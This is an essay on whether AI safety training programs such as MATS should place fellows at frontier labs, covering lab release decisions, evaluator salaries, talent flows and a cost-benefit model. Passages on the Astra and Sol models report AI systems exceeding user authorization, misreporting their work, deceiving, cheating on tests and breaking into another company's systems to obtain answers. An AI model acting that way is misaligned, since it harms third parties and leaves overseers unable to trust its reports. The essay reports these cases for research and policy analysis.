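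The numbers show that lab mentors didn't give everyone high marks. But if Habryka's explanation is right, the original worry is more serious, because the less committed fellows were the ones working with possible future employers. MATS could partly settle this by having a lab mentor and an outside mentor independently rate the same fellows. It could also check whether fellows with low ratings were more likely to end up in capabilities work.

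### OpenAI's release decisions in 2026

OpenAI's Astra models are a recent test of whether safety staff can affect a release. In early August 2026, after internal evaluations, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the first Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI paused some model work, while Anthropic said its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

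Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it decided that the model met the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The evaluations led OpenAI to release the model with much stronger protections against misuse, but didn't prevent the release.

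The people who wrote the policy may have mattered as much as those who ran the tests. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy influenced OpenAI to create its own framework. If so, a few people at Anthropic had some effect on how OpenAI handled Astra three years later. That is an achievement for inside staff, though an outside group could conceivably have proposed something similar.

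On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but didn't reliably stay within what users had authorized and didn't communicate well enough about the work it had done (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI also saw high levels of deception in the model, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

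OpenAI gave up a planned launch of GPT-6.2 Astra just before its developer conference, after researchers found that the model exceeded its instructions and then misreported what it had done. This is the best evidence that safety staff can stop a release. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want an agent that behaves this way. The delay was also short, and the model came out in November.

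A harder test would be a model that customers wanted but that mostly endangered other people. GPT-6 Astra came closer to that, and OpenAI released it. The new protections may have made the release reasonable. A donor can't infer from either decision what one more trained researcher would add, because a smaller team might have found the same faults.

### Broken promises and closed teams

OpenAI's record from 2024 is much less encouraging. That spring, several senior members of its superalignment team left, citing a lack of support. The team had reportedly not received the compute OpenAI had promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team (80,000 Hours).

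This strongly supports the objection that a lab will overrule its safety staff when their work gets expensive. Well-known leaders and a specific public promise weren't enough to protect the team's work, and a recent MATS fellow would have far less bargaining power.

OpenAI closed another safety team in 2026. A closure like this is harder to interpret than a broken promise, because a company can move people to other teams where they continue the same work. OpenAI's researchers still found the faults in GPT-6.1 that year. To tell whether the closure reduced safety staff's influence, we would need to know who took over the work and whether they had the same access to models and senior executives.

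Staff acting together can have a great deal of power. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in 2023 for alleged dishonesty, employees threatened to leave, and he returned and replaced the board. But the employees used their power to defeat the board, which was supposed to hold the chief executive to the company's mission. Safety staff who are a small minority of a workforce can't count on that kind of power.

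### Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic should be a favorable case for inside influence, since its founders cared about safety and it has hired many safety researchers. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training.

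That is disappointing for anyone who hoped that these researchers had already made the models safe. If capabilities keep improving, the main reason for the low risk will disappear, and safeguards will have to improve to keep it low. But METR was judging how safe the models were, and staff may have reduced the risk somewhat without being the main reason it was low. Advocates of joining could also say that the need for better safeguards is why Anthropic needs more safety researchers. Someone who thinks the problem is too hard to solve at a lab in the time available would draw the opposite conclusion.

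### Warning people outside

Someone inside a lab may learn of a danger months before the public does, especially if the lab uses its strongest models internally before releasing them. One former OpenAI employee testified about AI safety to a US Senate committee. Daniel Kokotajlo, who did policy research at OpenAI, later founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the *AI 2027* report.

The writer who advises against all lab jobs is sympathetic to this argument but doubts that it applies to most new hires. Labs worry about leaks and will probably reserve the most important information for senior people. A whistleblower can usually speak out only once, because even if the law prevents the lab from firing her, the lab can keep her away from sensitive work. There may also never be an obvious moment to speak. What looks alarming to an expert may not convince a politician, so she may keep waiting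 for better evidence until it's too late.

A lab can also use money to discourage people from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed. The company ended the practice after a public outcry (80,000 Hours).

One commenter who disagreed with Ellen suggested that capabilities researchers might give more effective warnings than safety researchers. They may see more of what the lab is developing, and their fears are harder to dismiss than safety researchers', whose job is to look for risks. This is plausible, but it is a weak reason to take a capabilities job, because the work itself would continually make the models more powerful, while the chance to give a useful warning might never come.

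### How the job might change the researcher

A fellow may join a lab with firm views about risk and gradually lose them. One of the 80,000 Hours experts had noticed that people at labs tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected motivated reasoning and social pressure. Another wouldn't have been surprised to hear of someone who joined a lab to learn machine learning, made friends there, and came to think that the risk was overblown. This person might never have heard an argument that would have persuaded them when they joined.

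Money can have a similar effect. Employees with shares gain if the lab does well, and pay spread over several years rewards them for staying. The researcher who was about to join a safety team worried most about the effect on people who decide on releases, but thought junior staff could be affected too. Shares that are hard to sell make this worse. Anthropic's shares have since begun trading publicly, which should eventually help its staff, but anyone who keeps their shares still has a financial interest in the company's success.

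All of this is plausible, but the evidence is mostly impressions. People who already think alignment is easy may be more willing to join labs, which would produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. Lab staff could also be right, since they see more of the models than outsiders do. It would help to ask fellows what they believe about the risk when they finish training and again three years later, wherever they work.

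One expert recommended spending part of a career inside labs and part outside. Another advised people in capabilities roles to keep friends who worry about AI and to keep reading research on the risks.

### Lending credibility to a race

A good safety team can make a lab look responsible. Ellen thinks this helps labs recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell products. The writer who tells engineers not to join goes further, arguing that most safety work at labs either enables them to keep building larger models or gives them an excuse to. On this view, all labs are under so much pressure to move fast that a newcomer has no realistic chance of slowing one down. She would have to gain influence without absorbing the company's outlook, then survive the backlash when she used that influence.

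The usual reply is that if a safety researcher turns down a lab job, somebody less concerned about safety will take it, and the lab will look just as responsible. One more junior researcher probably adds very little to a lab's reputation. Ellen answers that this reply considers only one person's decision. She argues that if careers advisers and the whole safety community stopped supporting jobs at labs, they would send a public signal that no single refusal could.

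The argument for a boycott is stronger for donors than for an individual fellow, because a foundation that trains hundreds of people is making something closer to a collective choice. But a boycott would remove many of the people most likely to object from inside the labs. Its main benefit would come from changing what politicians and the public think, and nobody has shown that it would do so.

Ellen also warns that managers can tell safety staff to do product work. He had heard third-hand that Google was making DeepMind safety researchers spend some of their hours on Gemini, but he couldn't confirm it. The story is weak evidence about Google, though the risk exists at any company.

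Two commenters discussing the essay against all lab jobs found that they disagreed about more basic questions. One expected successful alignment to look like ordinary deep learning research, with close attention to how training shapes a model's behavior, and said the labs seemed to be making a serious attempt. The other thought that labs' leaders were only pretending to try and would sideline anyone whose findings threatened profits, and suspected that many people believe in the ordinary approach because it lets them take well-paid, enjoyable jobs without guilt. The first replied that one could say the same of theorists who would rather have a pleasant nonprofit job than compete in mainstream machine learning.

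That answer is fair, and suspicion about motives doesn't help either side's argument much. A more skilled safety team won't help much if no lab has a realistic way to align a very powerful model, and the team's main effects may then be on the lab's products and reputation. But if ordinary research can work, getting good people into the labs that build those models is one of the most useful things a training program can do. The events at OpenAI and Anthropic don't settle whether it can.

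### How 80,000 Hours reached "it's complicated"

80,000 Hours, which has probably considered the question longer than any other careers adviser, began by asking 22 experts whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities. It published 11 anonymous replies. One expert thought that companies had no plan to stop AI from destroying the world and that nobody should publish capabilities advances. Another saw a lot of value in having people who worry about AI risk throughout AI organizations, partly because safety work is so hard to distinguish from capabilities work.

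The survey is a good source of arguments but a poor guide to how opinion is divided. 80,000 Hours deliberately chose people it knew to have a range of views, which partly explains why they disagreed. It also asked them about roles that advance capabilities, so their answers bear only indirectly on safety jobs. Two further surveys informed the later advice.

80,000 Hours' advice on working at AI labs became more cautious over time. In 2023, the summary of *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risk, and listed the chance to shape a lab's approach as an advantage. The 2024 revision, made after the events at OpenAI, changed "many roles" to "some roles" and removed influence on the lab from the summary's list of advantages. It also said that the hope of changing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

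80,000 Hours recommends certain jobs in safety research, governance, safety policy and information security, and thinks they can reduce risk even at a company that is making things worse overall. It advises people to avoid most other jobs at a lab unless they have great confidence in the lab's leadership. It also rejects the argument that taking a harmful job doesn't matter because somebody else would do it, since a lab presumably offers the job to the person it expects to do it best.

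In July 2024, *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* argued that OpenAI had been so manipulative and reckless that charities shouldn't go out of their way to give it free resources. 80,000 Hours kept some of the listings, giving information security as an example. It argued that even a reckless lab would want to keep its models from leaking to competitors, and that the world is better off if they don't leak. It also added a note to the listings for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that linked to its advice on working at AI companies, much as Ellen had suggested.

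The article's last dated update is from August 2024, before any of the Astra decisions. A newer page that cites work from 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, is more optimistic about people who already work at labs. It warns that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon", and reports that OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities won clarifications and commitments. This is some evidence that current staff can get results, though persuading a company to clarify its politics is probably easier than persuading it to give up a profitable model.

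The page's other two examples from OpenAI are Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, the company's former governance lead, who is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Both did the work that 80,000 Hours praises after leaving OpenAI. For some people, then, a lab job may be most useful as preparation for later work, provided they are willing to give up the salary and leave.

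## What do evaluators, nonprofits and governments lose when trainees join labs?

A researcher who takes a safety job at Anthropic can't also audit Anthropic on the public's behalf, work for a government or run a nonprofit. She can still mentor newcomers, as Anthropic's researchers do at MATS, but mostly on topics that interest Anthropic. So donors who paid for her training may strengthen a lab's safety team while the organizations that are supposed to check the lab stay short of staff.

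Evaluators, nonprofits and governments lose a trainee to a lab only if they would otherwise have hired her, or if she would have started an evaluator or nonprofit herself. In 2024, defenders of lab jobs could point out that there were few jobs elsewhere. By 2026, at least one outside evaluator had money to hire but couldn't find enough people.

### METR's vacancies

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk claims, advertised research jobs at $285,548 to $503,116 a year in *Member of Technical Staff* (2026). Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but that a shortage of people held it back. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relayed the interview in August, put METR's staff at 35. Barnes wanted to make the team many times larger. METR researcher Neev Parikh said the shortage already limited which questions the nonprofit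 could study, especially about how models reason internally.

METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top labs. Its salary range has about the same maximum as Anthropic's for alignment research but starts about $64,000 lower. METR also offers no equity, which can be worth a great deal at a lab. Because it refuses donations from frontier labs and their employees, it can't ask newly rich lab staff for money to help it compete. Its president, Chris Painter, thought more lab employees might join if governments set clear rules for AI.

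METR's complaint is more convincing than most employers' because it publishes what it will pay. Even so, a $500,000 job may be vacant because METR's hiring bar is very high. If it mainly needs senior people, a recent MATS fellow who joins OpenAI isn't someone METR could have hired this year, though it might have been able to hire her in five years.

METR's workload is also growing. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that the model repeatedly cheated on hard tests. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to get test answers, and it asked METR and Redwood Research to help investigate. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and proposed that other labs do the same. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each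 took ten such evaluators, that would require 30 people, nearly as many as METR employed in August.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Better training programs could help with staffing but would do little about independence or authority.

Outside groups could also hire people who have never worked in AI safety. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How much technical talent is there?* that 403 consultancies employ about 1,100 people capable of technical machine learning research, with an 80% interval of roughly 250 to 3,200. Eight firms then did a three-day trial in which they programmed a method for making a model unlearn data. Five earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical safety work. But even very good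 firms wanted someone else, such as a senior alignment researcher, to choose the research direction. Consultancies might therefore replace some of the junior researchers who go to labs, but they would make experienced researchers outside the labs more valuable.

### Whom Anthropic hired

Barnes also took part in a 2026 forum exchange about which organizations had used up the field's experienced people. She defended METR, writing that only two or three of its staff had been working full-time on technical safety before they joined. Another commenter named 14 METR staff, including Barnes, who had been around the field for years and would probably otherwise be doing related work. Barnes replied that several of them had come from university, grantmaking or policy, but she accepted that some counted and that she had overstated her first claim.

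Barnes then listed 30 people at Anthropic who she thought had previously done technical safety work. Of these, 21 had spent several years on safety at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, including Jan Leike, Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan. The other nine, including Evan Hubinger, Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman, had worked full-time on safety in universities or nonprofits. She wrote the list from memory and expected it to contain about two mistakes. She thought there were probably another 30 who were less clear examples or whom she was unsure about.

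The list is good evidence that Anthropic has gathered many experienced safety researchers, but weaker evidence of what outside organizations lost. The 21 moved from one lab to another, so outside organizations lost nothing unless some of them would otherwise have left the labs. The nine are a more direct loss. They are equal in number to about a quarter of METR's staff, and experienced researchers are the ones who can supervise others. The list also leaves out anyone who moved the other way, and Barnes competes with Anthropic for the same researchers.

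One commenter agreed with Barnes that Anthropic had done massive damage to the supply of technical safety researchers, and thought Google DeepMind had done moderate damage, offset by the many people who would rather live in London. Others objected to counting only technical researchers, because they thought the field had a worse shortage of founders, generalists and good communicators. If they're right, the outside world loses less than Barnes's list suggests when a typical fellow joins a lab, and much more when the fellow could have led an organization.

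### What a government institute pays

The UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government and competes with labs for staff in London. Its job notice *Misuse Red Team*, which has a September 2026 deadline, lists the institute's full pay scale. An earlier Anthropic notice offered £250,000 to £270,000 for alignment research in London.

| Employer | Level or job | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|
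| AI Security Institute | Level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| AI Security Institute | Level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| AI Security Institute | Level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| AI Security Institute | Level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| AI Security Institute | Level 7 | £145,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, London | £250,000–£270,000, plus equity |

Anthropic's lowest figure is 72% higher than the institute's highest. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, but nearly half of a Level 7 salary is a technical allowance that isn't part of the base. The pension contribution at that level is about £21,600, which brings the total to around £167,000, or two thirds of Anthropic's minimum before equity.

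Few people at the institute could easily get the Anthropic job. Anthropic wanted significant engineering experience, and warned London applicants that they might not hear back unless they were an unusually strong fit. The salary gap matters most for senior researchers, whom the institute hires on the same pay scale. The institute still attracts some people from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind despite the lower salary. It offers access to several frontier models before release, and research without product pressure.

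### Akash's objection to training people for labs

Akash, the reader who questioned MATS's focus in 2024, argued that labs were extremely popular with applicants and could recruit and pay technical people far more easily than governments could. He accepted that a lab's alignment team was sometimes the best place for a fellow, but he doubted that MATS would be most valuable as "an upskilling program for the scaling labs."

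Akash also rejected the idea that MATS had to take its fellows' interests as given, since it chose both the fellows and the mentors. ERA had decided that two thirds of its fellows would work on governance, including technical governance, and he wanted MATS to move in that direction.

Ryan Kidd asked in return how many people the government institutes, METR and Apollo Research were actually hiring, and whether they wanted technical or policy staff. He added that governance mentors were hard to find. MATS had approached seven people in summer 2023, and only one was interested. It later approached 25 more, seven of whom expressed interest. By then it had four governance mentors for summer 2024. Other fellowships were already using many of the potential mentors.

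Neel Nanda thought the outside evaluators were solid options, but mainly for the 18% of that cohort who worked on evaluations or demonstrations. For interpretability, the main alternatives to the labs were Apollo and some university groups. Research on overseeing models generally needed a lot of compute and access to frontier models. Redwood did good work on control but, as far as he knew, wasn't hiring.

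Fellows could in principle have created their own jobs, but Kidd knew many alumni who had struggled to get funding for new projects. Another commenter thought $300,000 would pay for three people and their compute for about nine months, and that founders could reasonably raise that much. The reply was that the estimate was a bit low, and that it wasn't clear why anyone thought the money would be easy to raise. Nanda was wary of inexperienced researchers starting organizations at all, because starting one is so difficult.

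These answers were reasonable for fellows who needed a job that year, but they don't really address Akash's point about selection, because MATS had helped determine how many fellows wanted to do interpretability. Kidd partly accepted this. He suggested that people choosing between two useful jobs might take the one with better pay and conditions, without considering what happens when many others do the same.

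He thought MATS could make that problem worse only if labs kept hiring and outside groups failed to make attractive offers. He thought labs were unlikely to keep hiring, because each extra researcher would add less. That prediction now looks wrong, since by January 2026 he was describing an alignment team at Anthropic that tripled every year. But METR now has jobs that pay close to lab salaries. The argument from access has also weakened for evaluation work, because the AI Security Institute and METR can both test unreleased models, although the labs decide what METR sees.

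Akash's case is therefore stronger now than when he made it, at least for fellows who could do well in either place, but it is still weak for fellows whose research needs access that only lab employees have.

### Leaving a lab, or founding something else

Barnes worked at OpenAI until 2022, before she founded METR. According to METR's staff profile *Beth Barnes*, she helped OpenAI develop safety targets and checked its code models for misalignment before release. She told Business Insider that her time there convinced her the industry needed a research organization independent of AI companies, so METR might not exist if she had gone straight to a nonprofit.

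Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition makes every frontier lab spend too little on safety, and that the public won't demand restraint while only the companies can see what their newest systems do. Josh Engels, who left Google, was also moving into independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). These cases are weak evidence of which way most researchers move, because the news covers resignations like these but rarely covers moves from nonprofits to labs.

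Former lab staff bring knowledge that an outsider would struggle to get, but they also have friends at the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from the audit. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. It could also assign people to check labs where they haven't worked, though they would know less about those labs.

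Some fellows create outside jobs without first working at a lab. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organization, including Apollo Research. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reports that applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers in the field grew 1.25-fold. At that rate, the field would be about six times larger in eight years, and he wants it to be 10 to 100 times larger. He thinks it lacks founders partly because research jobs bring more pay and status. If a potential founder joins a lab, the field outside the labs would then lose both her work and the jobs she would have created.

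Oliver Habryka replied that scaling up the field mostly supplies more people to the labs, and that a young person encouraged to found something "in AI safety" will probably end up selling training environments to those labs. Kidd knew of only two such startups with roots in AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. Habryka expected many more of these startups because the business had only recently become very profitable. The numbers support Kidd so far, but each organization counts equally, whether it is a three-person project or METR.

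### Does time at a lab pay off later?

Suppose 100 fellows join labs and, at the end of each year, 5% of those still there leave for outside organizations and don't come back. After five years, they will have done a combined 48 or so years of outside work. If 20 of the 100 would otherwise have gone straight to outside jobs and stayed, those 20 would have done 100 years of outside work in the same period. To make up the difference, the former lab staff would have to be slightly more than twice as productive per year as those 20 would have been.

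Over ten years, the former lab staff do about 198 years of outside work and the other 20 do 200, so the totals are nearly equal even if lab experience makes nobody more productive. The 5% figure is invented, and the calculation ignores anything the fellows achieve while at the labs. But it shows that labs are a much better training ground for outside experts when there is plenty of time than when there is little. A donor who expects dangerous AI within three years shouldn't count on many of these people leaving the labs soon enough to help.

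MATS could replace the invented rate with a real one if its career data includes the dates of each job. It would divide the number of moves from labs to outside organizations by the total years alumni had spent at labs, and the number of moves the other way by the total years they had spent at outside organizations. Ten moves out of labs over a combined 200 years at labs would be a rate of 5% a year.

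It is harder to tell whether experience in labs makes people better at work outside them, because labs may hire the strongest fellows, who would have done well anywhere. MATS could look at fellows who had offers from both a lab and an outside organization, and compare how many of those who chose each were leading a team or organization outside the labs five years later.

METR and the AI Security Institute could measure part of their current loss more directly by counting the candidates who turned them down for a lab. This count would miss people who never applied because they already had a lab job. But if few candidates turn them down for a lab and most vacancies stay open because no applicant is qualified enough, training more senior researchers would help these organizations more than steering junior ones away from the labs.

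## How many hires into capabilities work would cancel the gain from one safety researcher?

By Kidd's latest count, MATS alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles 8 to 1. The net effect would still be negative if one capabilities hire did more harm than eight safety hires did good. Kidd thinks one safety researcher instead outweighs several capabilities hires, and his estimate of how many has grown at least tenfold in three years.

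### Kidd's two estimates

In 2023, Kidd answered critics of MATS by estimating that one more median scholar working on safety would offset 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. He thought most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation", while safety research had more easy discoveries left. He also thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers. By his estimate, five would cancel the gain from at most one safety scholar.

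In 2026 he put the break-even point nearer 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, though he said that 10 wasn't crazy. He gave the new figure in a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, and didn't explain the change. One possible reason is that the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field in both money and staff, as 80,000 Hours points out, so one more capabilities researcher adds less to the total than in 2023.

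Both estimates are for median researchers, which makes them less useful here. Somebody who improves image generators may well do little harm. A fellow who joins a frontier lab's pretraining team helps build the models that donors worry about most, so far fewer such hires would probably cancel the gain from one safety researcher. Kidd hasn't given a figure for that kind of hire.

### Why a better ratio can still mean more risk

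The main argument for a high break-even number is that safety is the smaller field. Another commenter under Bergal's essay illustrated this with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sends 500 people into each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considered this much better, even with half the fellows going into capabilities work, which they thought was a very pessimistic assumption.

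Adding 500 people to each field increases safety research by 50% and capabilities research by only 5%. If a 1% increase in safety research does as much good as a 1% increase in capabilities research does harm, one safety hire makes up for ten capabilities hires. But the sizes of the two fields don't tell us whether those effects are equal. If a 1% increase in capabilities research did ten times as much harm, one capabilities hire would cancel out one safety hire, and adding 500 people to each field would have no net benefit.

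The ratio also doesn't account for time. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of MIRI imagines that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in every area, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people working at once can do 900 of those. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, no matter how many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers have just enough time to finish. But if it comes two years sooner in exchange for completing all 900 of the other person-years, they can't finish the four projects in time.

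The forum example fails this test. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, adding 5% more shortens the time to AGI from 26 years to about 24.8. The ratio improves to 7:1, but the long projects are still unfinished when AGI arrives.

This result depends on there being only one year to spare. In this model, losing two years would do no damage if AGI were 40 years away, and the long projects would fail either way if it were ten years away. One reader replied to Soares that timelines might matter less than how long the world has between understanding roughly how to build AGI and reaching strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5 to 1% of the future. Keeping the systems in use close to what is technically possible could lengthen the period, so on this view some capabilities work might help.

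### A rough model of net benefit

Let *S* be the number of trainees who go into safety work and *C* the number who go into capabilities work. Let *a* be the share of safety hires who are truly additional, meaning that without the training the field would have had neither them nor anyone equally good in their place. Let *f* be the fraction of safety work that also speeds up capabilities. Finally, let *h* be the harm done by one capabilities hire, relative to the good done by one safety hire. The net benefit, measured in safety hires, is

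*aS* − *h*(*C* + *fS*).

This counts every capabilities hire as additional, which is harsh on the training program.

If *S* = 8 and *C* = 1, to match Kidd's ratio, and *f* = 0.2 and *a* = 1, which are only illustrative values, the net benefit is 8 − 2.6*h*. This turns negative only if *h* exceeds about 3.1, meaning that one capabilities hire does about three times as much harm as a safety hire does good.

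If half of the safety hires would have been hired anyway, and half of the rest took jobs that someone equally good would have filled, then *a* = 0.25 and the net benefit turns negative once *h* exceeds about 0.77. The table gives this threshold for other values of *f*.

| Fraction of safety work that also speeds up capabilities (*f*) | Threshold for *h* if *a* = 1 | Threshold for *h* if *a* = 0.25 |
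|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

Kidd's 2023 estimate amounts to an *h* of 0.1 to 0.2, and his 2026 estimate to 0.01. Every threshold in the table is higher than these, though the lowest only just exceeds 0.2. At *h* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.2, the training does more good than harm if at least about 7% of the safety hires are additional. So a rough value of *a* is enough for somebody who accepts Kidd's estimates, but not for somebody who thinks *h* is near 1.

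A high *h* could mean that safety hires achieve very little, even if capabilities hires aren't especially dangerous. One commenter on Bergal's essay thought that most current alignment work was useless, as most work in any field is, and expected more good to come from helping people understand the situation. If that's right, even a little harm could outweigh what a typical technical fellow contributes.

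When *a* is low, the model also overstates the program's harm, because it counts the side effects of all safety work, including work that people would have done without the training. If it counted only the side effects of additional safety hires, the threshold at *a* = 0.25 and *f* = 0.2 would rise from 0.77 to about 1.4. If only a quarter of the capabilities hires were additional too, *a* would cancel out and the threshold would return to 3.1. The threshold therefore depends heavily on whether training changes the careers of people who go into safety more often than those of people who go into capabilities.

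### Does training change careers?

Kidd told his critics in 2023 that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway. If so, some of the capabilities hires would have happened without MATS, which helps his case. But we can't infer *a* from that, because those scholars might otherwise have joined a safety team or worked on ad targeting. If a scholar who joins a safety team would otherwise have joined a capabilities team, MATS has added a safety researcher and removed a capabilities researcher, which is better than the model allows for. Kidd hadn't observed what similar people did without MATS.

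In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, few of the 60% who credited a field-building project meant research training. When Bergal's team asked 329 people for their top four influences, 25% listed a university group, 20% listed 80,000 Hours, and 12% listed effective altruism conferences. Six people listed MATS, and seven listed bootcamps run by Redwood Research. MATS was tiny from 2020 to 2022, the period the survey mostly covered, so its low count doesn't show that it had little influence, but the 60% figure is hardly evidence about fellowships.

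Bergal also warns that her team found some respondents through capacity-building organizations, and that people answering a funder's questions may have had its grantees in mind. Even a perfect sample wouldn't give us *a*. The list Neel Nanda gave Bergal included an online novel, a summer camp, a student group, a call with 80,000 Hours and several internships. He had nearly taken a job at the trading firm Jane Street, so something on the list probably mattered, but we can't tell which items were necessary.

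Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, was more definite, telling Bergal that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS. He also credited personal grants, people who encouraged him and philanthropic start-up funding. If all four were necessary, each contributor can truthfully say that Apollo exists because of them, and adding up the claims for all four would count Apollo four times.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs and found that none had published a comparison group. The programs that discussed what participants would have done otherwise had only asked the participants themselves. She called MATS one of the most transparent, but noted that 30% of its surveyed alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Such keen people are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS's apparent effect may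 be due to selecting them.

Kidd replied by repeating that MATS is mainly meant to speed people up. In its alumni survey, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months, though these figures are self-reported. In the model, if a fellow enters the field a year earlier than she otherwise would, and her work matters only for the next five years, *a* is 0.2. If it matters for only two years, *a* is 0.5. Kidd expects AGI within a few years, so on his view speeding people up is worth a good deal.

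### Comparing people who just got in with people who just missed

Thomas-Walters proposes that programs track the people they nearly accepted, as economists often do with applicants to schools and universities. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) compared barely admitted and barely rejected applicants to public universities in Texas. Those who just got in were 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree and eventually earned 8% more.

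Simply comparing alumni with everyone else can be very misleading. Abdulkadiroglu, Angrist and colleagues found that New York City's top-graded schools improved results, but by much less than a plain comparison suggested. The bias was especially bad for schools that screen their applicants, as MATS does.

MATS has more than one selection cutoff that a study could use to compare applicants. According to the unsigned analysis of data from MATS (2026), about 600 applicants for summer 2026 reached the last stage on the basis of a numerical score. Mentors almost never ranked those who had only just got through, so hardly anyone near that cutoff became a fellow. Comparing applicants on either side of it would therefore reveal almost nothing about the fellowship's effect.

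The more useful comparison is between the roughly 120 people who got offers and the 63 on the waiting list. Mentors' judgment determines who gets an offer, so the comparison works best between applicants whom the same mentor ranked close together. Those applicants are probably quite similar, since information from applications explained only 8 to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort.

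Suppose that 18 months later, 70% of 60 low-ranked fellows work in safety, compared with 55% of 60 people from the waiting list. The 15-point gap would suggest that about a fifth of the fellows in safety jobs are there because of MATS. But with groups this small, the margin of error is about 17 points either way, so MATS might have had no effect. Combining five such cohorts would reduce the margin to about 8 points. Thomas-Walters suggests combining several programs for this reason.

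The same records would show whether people who narrowly got in were more likely to end up in capabilities jobs than people who narrowly missed. That comparison would replace the model's assumption that every capabilities hire is additional. The records wouldn't show whether someone equally good would otherwise have taken a fellow's job. Thomas-Walters suggests finding that out by asking hiring managers what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

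Some people on the waiting list will get in after all, or join Astra or another fellowship, so the comparison would partly be between MATS and its rivals. If the outcomes were no different, MATS might add little beyond what the other programs offer, but donor-funded training as a whole could still matter a lot.

People near the line are the right ones to study if a donor is deciding whether to pay for 130 places instead of 120, but they may not be if the donor is deciding whether MATS should exist. A commenter who selects participants for ML4Good, a training program, said it ran mostly for its three best participants, who often had more impact than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody has the data to settle this.

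Another commenter wanted MATS to go further and choose one cohort's fellows partly by lottery. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want the best people, and that there is too little time before AGI to waste a cohort. Thomas-Walters replied that urgency is a reason to study past applicants, since doing so would not make any cohort worse. She seems right, provided MATS gets consent or finds another lawful basis for using old applications. In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job notice from September, MATS concedes that its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be" and sets counterfactual impact as the standard.

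### Should capacity building answer for the labs?

The model treats all capabilities hires as equally harmful, but someone who founds a frontier lab could matter more than hundreds of ordinary hires. A reader of Bergal's essay argued that capacity building by people worried about existential risk, loosely construed, had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The reader wrote that if those count, capacity building has probably done much more harm than good so far.

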